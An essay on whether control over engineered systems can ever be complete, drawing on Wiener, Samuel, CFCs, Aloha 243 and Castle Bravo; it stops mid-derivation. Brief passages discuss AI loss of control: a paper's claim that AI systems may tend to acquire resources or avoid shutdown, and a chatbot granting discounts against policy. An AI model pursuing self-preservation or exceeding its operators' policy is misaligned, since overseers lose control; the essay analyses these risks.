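# Waywardness in engineered systems: whether control over a transformative technology is ever complete

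## What complete control would mean

Engineered systems sometimes behave in ways their makers neither intended nor foresaw. Waywardness is an ordinary word for this tendency, not a settled technical term. Engineers speak of faults, side effects, emergent behaviour or unintended consequences, depending on their field. Much of engineering practice aims to limit waywardness. Whether any practice can eliminate it is an old question, and it matters most for transformative technologies, which can change most of an economy or a society.

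The question covers artefacts of every kind. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), following earlier philosophical work, defines an artefact as an object that people make intentionally to serve a purpose. Spoons, coins and satellites are all artefacts.

The harm from an unintended action can depend greatly on which device performs it. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, a history of attitudes to technology in that decade, reports that missile tests near Pomona, California, made garage doors in the city fly open. Residents then worried that opening a garage door might launch a missile. The door openers were probably responding to radio signals from the tests, and presumably nobody who designed either device had meant to connect the two. A garage door that opens by accident is a nuisance its owner can fix by closing it, but an accidental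 missile launch would be far more serious. Hong notes that an American president had two or three hours before bombers passed the point of no return, but only a few minutes to decide about intercontinental missiles, which nobody could call back after firing.

Surprise and harm are therefore separate, and waywardness becomes a safety problem only when they occur together. The garage doors of Pomona surprised everyone but, as far as Hong reports, hurt no one. A missile that lands where its crew aimed it does enormous harm without surprising its makers.

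### Control without prediction

In engineering, control means keeping a system's behaviour within chosen limits despite disturbances, which are any conditions that push the system away from those limits. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office building to be kept within 2 °C of 20 °C. A thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heating or cooling accordingly. A cold front, an open window and a crowded meeting all register only as a departure from the set temperature, and the thermostat responds without a weather forecast or any information about the cause.

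An eclipse is the opposite case, because astronomers can calculate one centuries ahead but nobody can delay it by a second. Chin and colleagues make the same point about sunrise, which is as reliable as anything people know of but will happen whatever anyone does. Prediction and control can therefore each exist without the other. People may still be able to keep a system within limits when its designer cannot foresee everything it will do, and they may forecast a failure perfectly but have no means of preventing it.

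The thermostat's control also has limits. A heater has a maximum output, and the system needs a wide enough range of responses to match the disturbances it meets, a condition that control theory calls requisite variety. A loading door left open in a hard frost, a power cut or a stuck relay will defeat it. Complete control would hold against every possible disturbance for as long as the system exists. No office heating system comes near that, and tenants don't ask for it. Engineers add the safeguards that seem worth their cost and accept the risk that remains, which is called residual risk.

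Part of that risk comes from chance and part from ignorance. Uncertainty is aleatory when it reflects chance variation that more knowledge of the same kind would not remove. In *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel that Hong discusses, one tiny condenser burns out and sets off a chain of events that ends with a hydrogen bomb on Moscow. A manufacturer who has tested thousands of condensers can state what fraction will fail in a year but not which ones. Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge that someone could in principle obtain. The link between missile tests and garage doors was epistemic, since a few measurements would probably have revealed it had anyone thought to make them. A risk calculation can include the failure rate of condensers but not a hazard that nobody has thought to investigate.

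The boundary between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose early work on random motion grew out of watching waves on the Charles River, described the problem in his autobiography. He wrote that, on Newton's assumptions, the present positions and speeds of the particles in a wave would fix its whole future, so all uncertainty about the wave would be ignorance. But instruments are limited, and a working physicist has to assign probabilities to many possible universes at once. The journalist Doug Hill's essay *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Technology and Society, 2017) quotes the passage and concludes from Wiener's career that people should act on the world with caution and humility.

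### The argument in four steps

Hill's lesson is the conclusion of an argument that many writers on technology have made in pieces. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Every artefact behaves in some ways that its makers did not foresee.
2. No method removes all such behaviour, or proves that none is left.
3. The harm that such behaviour can do grows with the power of the technology.
4. So caution should grow with that power.

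Caution here means adopting a technology more slowly, in ways that are easier to reverse, or only after stronger assurance. Assurance means justified confidence, based on proof, tests or operating experience, that a system meets its requirements.

*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), a philosophical paper about advanced AI systems, draws on Aristotle's account of made things to argue that nothing inside an artefact confines it to the function its maker intended. Designers of a complex artefact impose different ends at different levels, and these can interact to produce behaviour that nobody specified at any level. The artefact's many parts, each with its own causal powers, also interact with a complicated environment, and some of the results are accidental. The paper treats such behaviour as a standing feature of complex artefacts that people should manage rather than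 try to eliminate as a defect.

How much this proves depends on how one reads the first two steps. On a weak reading, they mean only that some surprise is always possible, which is close to trivial and hardly disputed. A spoon can pry open a paint tin, jam a waste disposal unit or conduct a current. No manufacturer has a complete list of what spoons might do, and nobody delays selling them for that reason. No finite description of an artefact covers every circumstance it may meet, so checking it against a description cannot rule out every surprise.

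The strong reading is that engineers can never make serious surprises rare enough. If each garage door opened by itself once in a hundred years, to take an invented figure, few owners would pay to improve on that. According to Hong, the Kennedy administration added 220 nuclear missiles to the American programme. If each of those launched itself once in a hundred years, the country could expect about two accidental launches a year. At one chance in a million per missile per year, it could expect one in roughly 4,500 years. The weak reading is true in all these cases, but they differ in how often the surprise happens and how much harm it does.

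The expected harm from waywardness is roughly the rate of serious surprises multiplied by the damage each one does, and step 3 concerns only the damage. If engineers can reduce the rate faster than the damage rises, a more powerful technology may be safer on balance than a weaker one, and step 4 does not follow from expected harm alone. Some defenders of precaution would still object that nobody can estimate the rate for a new technology. The dispute is therefore over the strong reading, and anyone who argues from the weak reading to the need for caution has left out the premise on which that conclusion depends.

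Step 2 also combines the claim that a system has no serious fault with the claim that someone can demonstrate this. The first can be true without the second, in which case users would be safe but have little justification for confidence. Whether they should hold back depends on the available evidence, not on whether the system is actually faulty.

### Wiener's warning of 1960

Wiener came to the argument through automation. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, in the 1940s, and by the end of the 1950s he thought the public had misunderstood what the new machines could do. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), the *Science* article that later writers return to, attacks the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers have not put in, and that people can therefore always interfere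 with a machine or change its policy.

Wiener's main evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). The simplest kind of game-playing program gives numerical weights to factors such as pieces won or lost and freedom of movement, then picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops playing from time to time to work out, from the record of past games, which weighting best matches the games that were won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could clearly beat the people who had programmed them, although they remained clumsy in the end game. He concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". The programmer had fixed the list of factors but had not chosen the final weights and could not foresee the tactics.

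Losing at checkers harms nobody, so Wiener's warning also depended on time. He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but machines work faster than people can think, and people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. Wiener compared the situation to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. Similarly, an off switch is of little use to an operator who lacks the information to tell when to press it.

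The faster a machine works, the more harm a mistake about its purpose can do before anyone notices. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His graver example was a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

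Judged by the four steps, the article claims less than its reputation suggests. Wiener did not claim that waywardness is incurable in principle, and his concession about eventual understanding suggests the opposite. His warning depends on speed, irreversibility and a badly stated purpose. The one working system he described in any detail supports the weak reading of the first step. The support for anything stronger comes from imagined cases and from fables such as the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom will not stop fetching water. He stated the third step most plainly in his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), in a passage that Hill's essay in Technology and Society quotes, writing that the penalties for errors of foresight "will be enormously increased as automatization comes into full use". He had already expressed the fourth in 1960, when he refused to assume that the faster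 people rush to use new powers, the better.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who had written the best-known checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, barring an infrequent malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reprinted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel had not softened much when he later commented on an earlier paper of Wiener's that he considered more level-headed. He referred to Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation" (*The Future of Automatic Machinery*).

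Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than they thought. Samuel was right that every move of his checkers program followed from rules he had written, but that does not mean he knew what the moves would be. As aelkus argues in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, there is always a gap between what people can specify about a program beforehand and what it does when it runs. A program can be wayward without magic or a will of its own, because its rules can have consequences that the programmer has not worked out. Samuel also granted, by making an exception for malfunctions, that machines sometimes depart even from their rules. His reply is a good answer to the fear that machines will acquire purposes from nowhere, but it does not solve the problem of foresight that Wiener raised.

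### Degrees of control

Wiener wrote of "completely effective" control and of its loss, but said little about the states in between. Chin and colleagues try to fill that gap. They were responding to the current debate about AI, and they complain that people in it discuss loss of control at length without first establishing what control is. They define being in control as being able to set goals that are plausibly within reach and then reliably achieve them. By this definition, nobody controls faster-than-light travel, because physics forbids it, or winning the lottery without cheating, because nobody can do it reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise either, since, as already noted, it needs no one's action.

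They name four conditions for control, and each can fail:

- People must be able to set goals and to change them.
- They need a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention.
- The system must have enough capacity to deal with the disturbances it meets.
- The goals of its parts must fit the goals of the whole.

A court that receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can examine lacks capacity. When an airline's chatbot grants discounts against company policy, the problem is a poor fit between goals. In both examples, people have become less able to get what they wanted, even though no machine has taken control of anything. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI systems can already cause this kind of loss while far below superintelligence, meaning intelligence well beyond that of humans.

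Control then becomes a matter of degree, and any claim about it has to specify who is in control and at what level. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company. A driver whose brakes fail has lost control of the truck, but the company may still deliver its parcels on time with the rest of the fleet. Stix and colleagues, whose work the paper discusses, grade loss of control by its severity and persistence. Watson and Brezovec are sceptical of the whole idea and hold that an outsider can only perturb a complex system, never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that the gentler methods these sceptics recommend, such as observing a system and shaping its conditions, are very close to what they themselves mean by control. That seems fair, but only because they no longer require control to be complete. By their standard, complete control is out of reach, but an engineer can be fully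 entitled to say that a plant is under control while knowing that some disturbance could defeat it.

The definition is so flexible that it contains no threshold. Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", and their example of a quantitative standard is computer equipment that must run within its operating conditions 95% of the time. That may be enough for an office server, but for a missile that must not launch by accident, someone has to choose a far stricter figure based on how much harm one launch would do, then find out whether engineers can meet it and how to verify that they have.

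## Why made things keep properties their makers did not choose

Whether engineers can meet a strict safety figure depends partly on where unwanted behaviour comes from. One very old view is that it comes from the materials.

In *Physics* (fourth century BC), Aristotle separates things that exist by nature, such as animals and plants, from made things, such as beds and coats. A natural thing has its own source of movement and rest, whereas a bed has an inherent tendency to change only because it consists of some natural material. Aristotle reports an argument by Antiphon, a Greek thinker of the previous century, that if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, "it would not be a bed that would come up, but wood". Antiphon inferred that the wood is the bed's real nature and that the carpenter's arrangement is incidental.

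Aristotle did not go that far. He thought form has the better claim to be called a thing's nature, because a thing is more fully what it is when complete than when it exists only potentially. The two could still agree that the carpenter rearranges the wood but leaves its own powers in place, so the bed can rot, warp or burn. Varnish slows the rot, but it has powers of its own, and an open tin of it may catch fire more easily than the bed.

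Antiphon's example shows that artefacts have properties nobody chose. But a burning bed is hardly wayward, since every carpenter knows that wood burns. To show that artefacts can also behave in ways nobody foresaw, the argument needs a further premise about what makers can know.

### From beds to complex artefacts

*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* tries to supply that premise for complex artefacts. It discusses the instrumental goals of AI systems, which are intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, that help with almost any final goal, but most of its reasoning would apply equally to a ship or a power station. The paper describes its framework as exploratory.

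Wood has no tendency towards sleep, so a bed's purpose comes from the people who make and use it, while the wood still behaves as wood. Similarly, silicon conducts electricity and circuits give off heat whatever task a computer is running. Complex artefacts also nest inside one another. Hardware is the raw material of a computing service, which is the raw material of a trained model, which becomes part of a product that an institution uses. This nesting is why a single artefact can serve conflicting purposes.

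Unintended behaviour arises in two ways. The first is what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, meaning whatever must be true for a given end to be achieved. A house needs bricks and beams in a certain arrangement, and a bed needs a stable, roughly level surface. These requirements follow from the end and the surroundings, whether or not anyone wrote them down. If training rewards a system for planning far ahead and its operators then run it where resources are scarce, the task may require it to acquire resources even though no designer asked for that.

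The second route is accident, in which separate chains of causes meet. In Aristotle's example, a man who is collecting money for a feast goes somewhere on other business and happens to get the money there. The garage doors of Pomona probably opened in much the same way.

These routes support different conclusions. Behaviour that follows from hypothetical necessity is regular, so a careful designer can predict it, and the paper itself calls it predictable. The paper also suggests a partial remedy, shortening the period over which a system plans to weaken its need for resources or self-preservation. That advice is hard to reconcile with its claim that nobody can stop such tendencies in the way a programmer fixes a bug. The word "necessity" is also too strong in many cases. A house needs walls, but they can be stone or timber, and most tasks can be finished without hoarding anything. Accidents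 are harder to dismiss, but without any indication of how often they happen or how bad they are, the argument supports only the weak reading.

### A refrigerant chosen because it was inert

Refrigerators of the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, all toxic, and leaks killed people in their homes. In 1928 the American chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, looked for a replacement that would neither burn nor poison anyone. They settled on dichlorodifluoromethane, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) later sold as Freon-12. At a meeting of the American Chemical Society in 1930, Midgley inhaled a lungful of the gas and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither very toxic nor flammable.

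CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they reacted with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere removed them. By the early 1970s manufacturers were producing hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year for refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and most of that eventually escaped. The British scientist James Lovelock measured one of the compounds in the air over the Atlantic in both hemispheres, and in *Nature* in 1973 he and two colleagues judged that they presented "no conceivable hazard".

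Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gas would finally go. Their answer appeared in *Nature* in June 1974 as *Stratospheric Sink for Chlorofluoromethanes*. CFCs do not dissolve in rain, and they do not absorb the sunlight that reaches the ground, so they survive for decades and drift up into the stratosphere. There, harder ultraviolet light breaks the molecule and frees a chlorine atom (Cl), which attacks ozone (O₃), the gas that shields the surface from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation:

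Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again. One atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction ties it up.

This forecast implied a slow loss, mostly at high altitude. But in May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported, also in *Nature*, that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third. Susan Solomon and others traced the speed of the loss to reactions on the surfaces of icy polar clouds, which the earlier models had left out. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs.

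Midgley wanted his gas to be inert, so the trouble it caused did not come from a leftover, unwanted property, as Antiphon's bed would suggest. Inertness made the gas safe in the kitchen but also let it carry chlorine to the stratosphere, so a list of its properties would not have revealed the problem to anyone who thought only about kitchens. This fault could be fixed. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many uses, contain no chlorine and do almost no damage to ozone. But they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to cut those too. Many household refrigerators now run on isobutane, which is flammable. Manufacturers have in effect gone back to a local hazard that they understand, and they limit it by using very little of the gas.

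### Why makers fail to foresee

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard list of reasons in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He was writing about human action in general, including laws and economic policies, but his categories fit engineering well:

- Ignorance. The actor lacks the relevant knowledge, sometimes because nobody has it and sometimes because finding out would cost too much time and effort.
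- Error. The actor misjudges the situation, often by assuming that what worked before will work again.
- Immediate interest. The actor wants the intended result so much that other consequences get no attention.
- Basic values. The actor feels bound to act in a certain way and does not consider where it leads.
- Self-defeating prediction. A public forecast changes what people do, and so spoils itself.

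Midgley's career includes one harm that came from ignorance and another that came from commercial interest. When he demonstrated Freon in 1930, the mathematician Sydney Chapman was only just publishing the first chemical theory of how ozone forms in the upper air, and nobody had reason to connect ozone with refrigerators. Midgley had also found, in 1921, that tetraethyl lead stops petrol engines from knocking. Physicians already knew that lead was poisonous, and workers at plants making the additive died of it in 1924. Public-health specialists warned against putting it into the air of every city, but companies sold it for decades. Only more research could have prevented the harm from Freon, while preventing the harm from leaded petrol required someone with the power to stop its sale.

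Merton also insisted that unforeseen consequences can be welcome. Aspirin went on sale in 1899 as a remedy for pain and fever, and physicians later discovered that it helps prevent blood clots.

In *Unruly Technology*, a 1988 article in *Social Studies of Science*, the British sociologist of science Brian Wynne argued that the working rules of a plant mostly come from its operators, although outsiders tend to imagine that designers write the rules and operators follow them. Operators keep meeting conditions that the designers did not consider. They improvise, and the improvisations that seem to work become the real rules. The official rules follow later, if at all. After an accident, investigators compare what happened with the rulebook and find violations, but they would have found similar ones on an ordinary day.

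An explosion at Abbeystead in Lancashire in May 1984 fits this account. The operators of a water-transfer scheme had been leaving a drainage valve partly open, so part of the tunnel emptied whenever the pumps were idle. Methane seeping from the surrounding rock collected in the empty space. When the pumps started, the water pushed the gas into an underground valve house that a group of local people were visiting. The gas ignited and killed 16 people. The designers had not allowed for methane, and whoever left the valve open had no reason to expect it.

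Improvisation also keeps plants running safely when the manual is wrong, so operators should not simply obey it. But if Wynne is right, a designer cannot fully specify a system's behaviour before people start to use it, because part of that behaviour is what those people do.

### Technologies that need room to vary

Some machines need part of their operation left open in order to work at all, unlike the earlier examples, in which the unchosen behaviour was a by-product the makers would have removed if they had known of it. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon made this case in *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958). He rejected the common belief that a machine becomes more perfect as it becomes more automatic. A fully automatic machine repeats a fixed cycle and can do little else. A more advanced one keeps what he called a margin of indeterminacy, a range within which its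 operation is not fixed beforehand, so that it can respond to information from outside. Simondon thought such machines need people to coordinate and interpret them, much as an orchestra needs a conductor.

A heater on a timer runs at times its owner can predict exactly, but a thermostat keeps the room at a better temperature because it has some leeway over when the heat comes on. That leeway is deliberate and limited, so it is not waywardness in itself, but it makes waywardness possible. For example, a thermostat fixed to a sunny wall responds to the sun on the wall and leaves the rest of the room cold.

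Schmidt (2022), in *Technology and the future*, takes the idea much further. He writes that engineers traditionally tried to remove instability, the condition in which a tiny difference at the start grows into a large difference in the outcome, but that what he calls late-modern technology builds it in on purpose. His main case is synthetic biology, the design or redesign of organisms for practical ends. The American entrepreneur Craig Venter, whose team announced in 2010 a bacterial cell controlled by a chemically synthesised genome, hoped that such organisms would one day replace oil and capture carbon dioxide. Schmidt thinks the core of the field is the attempt to use self-organisation, in which new structures and abilities form without anyone arranging the parts one by one. He thinks many descriptions of the field miss this and instead stress its engineering methods, the novelty of its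 organisms or its continuity with older gene technology.

Schmidt argues that designers who want cells to grow, multiply and adapt must give up some of their ability to predict the system, reproduce its behaviour and test it. Growth, multiplication and adaptation are forms of self-organisation, which requires a system to pass through unstable states, a result he takes from the physical chemists Grégoire Nicolis and Ilya Prigogine. In an unstable state, details too small to measure or control can decide what happens next. Schmidt does not believe that minor design changes can overcome this conflict. He draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who observed in the 1980s that an engineer working with dead matter is the only one acting, whereas living material acts as well.

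Risk assessors usually judge a new substance by comparing it with similar ones whose effects they know. This comparison is much less reliable for organisms if small differences between two of them can grow into large differences in behaviour. Schmidt also cites Jonathan Tucker and Raymond Zilinskas's warning that engineered microbes belong in a different risk category from toxic chemicals, because the microbes replicate and can evolve.

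Schmidt says that nobody knows whether synthetic biology will fulfil its promises, and he repeats the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's doubt about whether such a technology is technically possible at all. He also considers cell-free systems as an alternative. These carry out some of a cell's useful reactions without the living cell, and they would be less unstable and could not organise themselves in the same strong sense. Schmidt's earlier article, *Prospective Technology Assessment of Synthetic Biology* (2016), notes that Jonas wanted people to stay with the older, more controllable kind of technology, and that Drew Endy, a leading advocate of synthetic biology, has a similar preference. Practitioners can therefore partly choose whether to work with unstable systems.

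Unstable processes are also not always dangerous. A match works because a little friction starts a self-sustaining reaction, yet matches are fairly reliable. Brewers have depended on self-replicating yeast for thousands of years, and Schmidt grants that the worry about replication applies to some older biotechnology too. His reasoning shows that designers cannot predict the exact course of an unstable process, but they may still know the range of outcomes well enough. The potential harm depends on the organism and where it can live, so a microbe that dies outside its tank is less worrying than one that thrives in soil.

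### From every artefact to the ones that matter

All these arguments imply that a very wide class of things has surplus behaviour, meaning behaviour beyond what the maker chose. The Aristotelian version implies that everything people make has it. Most surplus behaviour matters little, as with the odd uses of a spoon.

CFCs were different because people released them in enormous quantities, they lasted for decades and could not be recalled, and the damage fell on something that everyone shares. The owner of a leaking refrigerator noticed only that it no longer kept food cold. These reasons have little to do with CFCs being artefacts. A chemist in 1950 could have established their quantity and persistence without knowing anything about ozone. European law now makes some use of such facts. Under the REACH regulation of 2006, authorities can list a substance as being of very high concern because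 it is very persistent and builds up strongly in living things, even if nobody has shown what harm it does. CFCs would probably have escaped that test, since they do not accumulate much in organisms, but the principle is sound, because regulators can sometimes measure how widely a substance's effects would spread before they know what those effects are.

### Things or institutions

Hipólito and Podosky reject this whole approach and locate the loss of control in human institutions rather than in the things themselves. On this view, describing materials as unruly excuses the people responsible too easily. Much of the evidence supports them. Chlorine atoms behaved the same way in 1985 as in 1930, and the change came when governments agreed to act. Between 1974 and the treaty, manufacturers disputed the science while production continued. Leaded petrol is an even clearer case, because companies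 sold it even though the hazard was familiar.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that large technical systems work only if people rearrange their surroundings to suit them. People then adjust their aims to what the systems can deliver, which he called reverse adaptation. He did not suppose that machines have wills. By then, the systems have partly shaped the institutions nominally in charge of them. For example, by the 1970s cold storage, air conditioning and much of the food trade relied on CFCs, so no government could have banned them overnight without causing a great deal of food to spoil.

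Winner's account weakens the objection, because an institution that a technology has reshaped is unlikely to control it independently. However, the account is hard to test, since almost any technology that people keep using could count as an example. The Montreal Protocol is also evidence against its more pessimistic versions, because it suggests that dependence on a technology is a matter of degree. Industrial countries ended nearly all their CFC production by 1996, less than a decade after signing, once substitutes were available at an affordable price.

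Better institutions could, as the objection says, have kept lead out of petrol in the 1920s, because physicians were already warning against it. But even a scrupulous regulator would have approved Freon in 1930, and probably welcomed it, because nobody yet knew that it could damage the ozone layer. The treaty also could not remove the Freon already in the air. Freon-12 stays there for about a century, and in a scientific assessment published in 2022, the World Meteorological Organization and its partners expected the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 state only around 2066.

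## When the designer's model leaves something out

The chemists who forecast a slow loss of ozone in 1974 understood how chlorine destroys it, but their calculations left out the icy polar clouds. Engineers face a similar problem. They can't test an aircraft in every condition it will meet over decades of service, so they rely on a model, a simplified description of the aircraft and its surroundings that they use to calculate what it will do. They build the model from general theory, such as the physics of cracks in metal, and from tests on parts and prototypes. Tests differ from real use, and engineers have to judge in advance which differences matter. If they judge wrongly, the aircraft may fail in a way they had no reason to look for.

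In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months. The manufacturer had pressurised a test section of cabin about 16,000 times before it cracked, but the lost aircraft had each made fewer than 1,300 pressurised flights. Investigators traced much of the difference to an earlier strength test, in which engineers had loaded the same section to twice its working pressure. The metal had yielded slightly at its most stressed points, which made it last longer under repeated loading. The passenger aircraft's cabins had undergone only a milder version of that test.

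*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) sorts such mistakes by whether they occur in the theory, the model or the calculation. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heat. The calculation may be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The model may be wrong even if the theory is sound, because it can apply the theory to an incomplete picture of the situation. Ord and colleagues consider a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the purpose requires, even if it isn't true in every detail, so the same model can be adequate for one user and inadequate for another.

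### The roof of Aloha 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 flying from Hilo to Honolulu was levelling off at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of its upper fuselage tore away. The escaping air swept flight attendant Clarabelle Lansing out of the cabin to her death. Eight other people suffered serious injuries, but the pilots landed on Maui with the front passengers strapped to their seats in the open air.

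In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) used this flight as the main case for a sociological theory of failure. Boeing's engineers had divided the thin aluminium skin into small panels bounded by metal straps. If a crack started, the straps would turn it aside, and the skin would flap open around one panel and release the pressure gently. The design also tolerated cracks of up to 40 inches, about a metre. The engineers expected the worst rupture to come from a broken engine blade, so they drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as intended. To test for metal fatigue, which is weakening from repeated loading, they pressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the design-life goal, and found no major cracks.

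FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a review of the accident by the American aviation regulator, explains how the aircraft failed at a joint where two sheets of skin overlapped by about three inches. Glue and three rows of rivets held the sheets together, and the designers intended the glue to carry the load from cabin pressure. Workers had to keep the glue at the temperature of dry ice until shortly before use. If moisture condensed in the joint or the glue cured too early, the bond was weak or missing in places. In service, damp air got between the sheets, corroded them and forced them further apart. The load passed to the rivets, whose countersunk holes left a knife edge in the upper sheet that concentrated the stress. Small cracks grew at many neighbouring holes at once, a condition called multiple site damage, and could suddenly join into a single long crack.

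This is probably what happened over Hawaii. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, concluded in a letter to the airline that numerous small cracks along one joint had linked up quickly, and that the cracking, loose straps, or both had defeated the fail-safe design (NTSB, 1989). *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, a later abstract on aircraft structures, states that the original design did not take multiple site damage into account.

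Boeing's engineers had assumed that the number of pressurisations determined fatigue. Aloha's aircraft had made 89,680 flights, more than the design goal of 75,000 but far fewer than the 150,000 cycles the test section had survived. The test section was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory, whereas the aircraft was 19 years old, badly glued and based beside a warm sea.

The belief in safe flapping also weakened a check that could have shown it was wrong. In the 1980s the industry introduced extra structural inspections for older aircraft, but it excluded the thin fuselage skin of the 737 because it assumed that any serious crack would flap open and be obvious. That assumption was wrong, and the exclusion gave mechanics less chance of discovering the problem before the roof came off.

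### Whether anyone could have known

Downer calls Aloha 243 an epistemic accident, meaning one that happens because a technological assumption proves false even though people had reasonable and logical grounds for holding it. This differs from the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accident," in which small faults that engineers understand combine in an unexpected way.

Downer argues from the philosophy and sociology of science that no finite set of tests can settle a claim beyond all doubt, so a false belief can look just like a true one to the competent people who hold it. Some accidents will therefore have no warning signs that anyone could have distinguished from the ordinary irregularities of a working machine. Downer infers that epistemic accidents are unavoidable, and that they are more likely in innovative systems, where engineers have less experience.

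The official summary, NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, instead gives the probable cause as the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect the damage. According to the 1989 letter, the airline knew that its 737s were accumulating flights at about twice the rate Boeing had assumed, in a corrosive climate, and its staff had already found a 7.5-inch crack along the same joint line on another of its 737s. Boeing had been sending out bulletins about the joints since 1972, and its 1987 alert covered all the joints, though the FAA required inspection of only one pair.

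Aloha inspected that pair of joints in November 1987. Investigators later worked out that one of them already had cracks of about 0.09 to 0.13 inches. The inspectors' electrical test reliably found cracks over 0.08 inches when it was used after the accident. A passenger boarding the last flight saw a crack in the fuselage but did not tell the crew.

The Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* reported at the time that one board member dissented and wanted to spread responsibility across the whole airline system, while the airline insisted it had fully complied with FAA requirements. Downer answers the general objection by arguing that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. He adds that Aloha is more an illustration than evidence, and that his thesis would hold without it.

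The two accounts are more compatible than either side suggests, because they apply to different dates. The designers of the 1960s had good reasons for their assumption, so the original mistake was epistemic in Downer's sense. By 1987 the manufacturer, the regulator and the airline all had reports of corroded and cracked joints, even if, according to the FAA review, they did not fully understand their implications. Better inspection at that point would probably have saved the aircraft. Aloha is therefore good evidence that a tested model can leave out something vital, but not that the resulting accident is unavoidable. Without Aloha as support, Downer's argument shows that fallible knowledge must sometimes lead to accidents but not how often, which is the weak reading again. Downer himself accepts that many accidents, perhaps most, result from correctable organisational errors.

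### Castle Bravo and its explanation

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, codenamed Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It released the energy of 15 million tonnes of TNT (15 megatons). Ord and colleagues give the forecast yield as 4 to 8 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

The usual explanation concerns the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. Lithium-6 readily absorbs a neutron and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. According to the story, the designers treated the commoner lithium-7 as practically inert, but the fast neutrons in the explosion broke it up as well:

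⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

The ³H is tritium, so the bomb had more fuel than anyone had counted. Ord and colleagues use the case as their main example of a model that was too narrow.

The lithium-7 explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), writing from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, call it false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They grant that physicists knew the reaction poorly. A paper published on the day of the test estimated its cross section, a measure of how likely a reaction is, at 50 millibarns, though for only one of the routes by which it can happen. By July a Los Alamos report had put the total at about 325 millibarns, close to the modern value. But when Bates and Chadwick ran the laboratory's current codes on the Bravo design, lithium-7 did not add very much to the yield. A colleague at Livermore, the other American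 weapons laboratory, got similar results with Livermore's codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect a mistake elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

Their article leaves out the detailed working, so outside readers cannot check the result. Still, agreement between two laboratories' codes seems better evidence than a story handed down in books and internal documents. The designers' model was seriously wrong on either account, but if Bates and Chadwick are right, people spent decades repeating the wrong diagnosis of one of the best-known examples of an incomplete model.

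### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that the figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen with the argument sound or with it flawed, and these possibilities exclude each other, so:

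P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X|A), the probability of X given A, multiplied by P(A). The same holds for "not A", which gives:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

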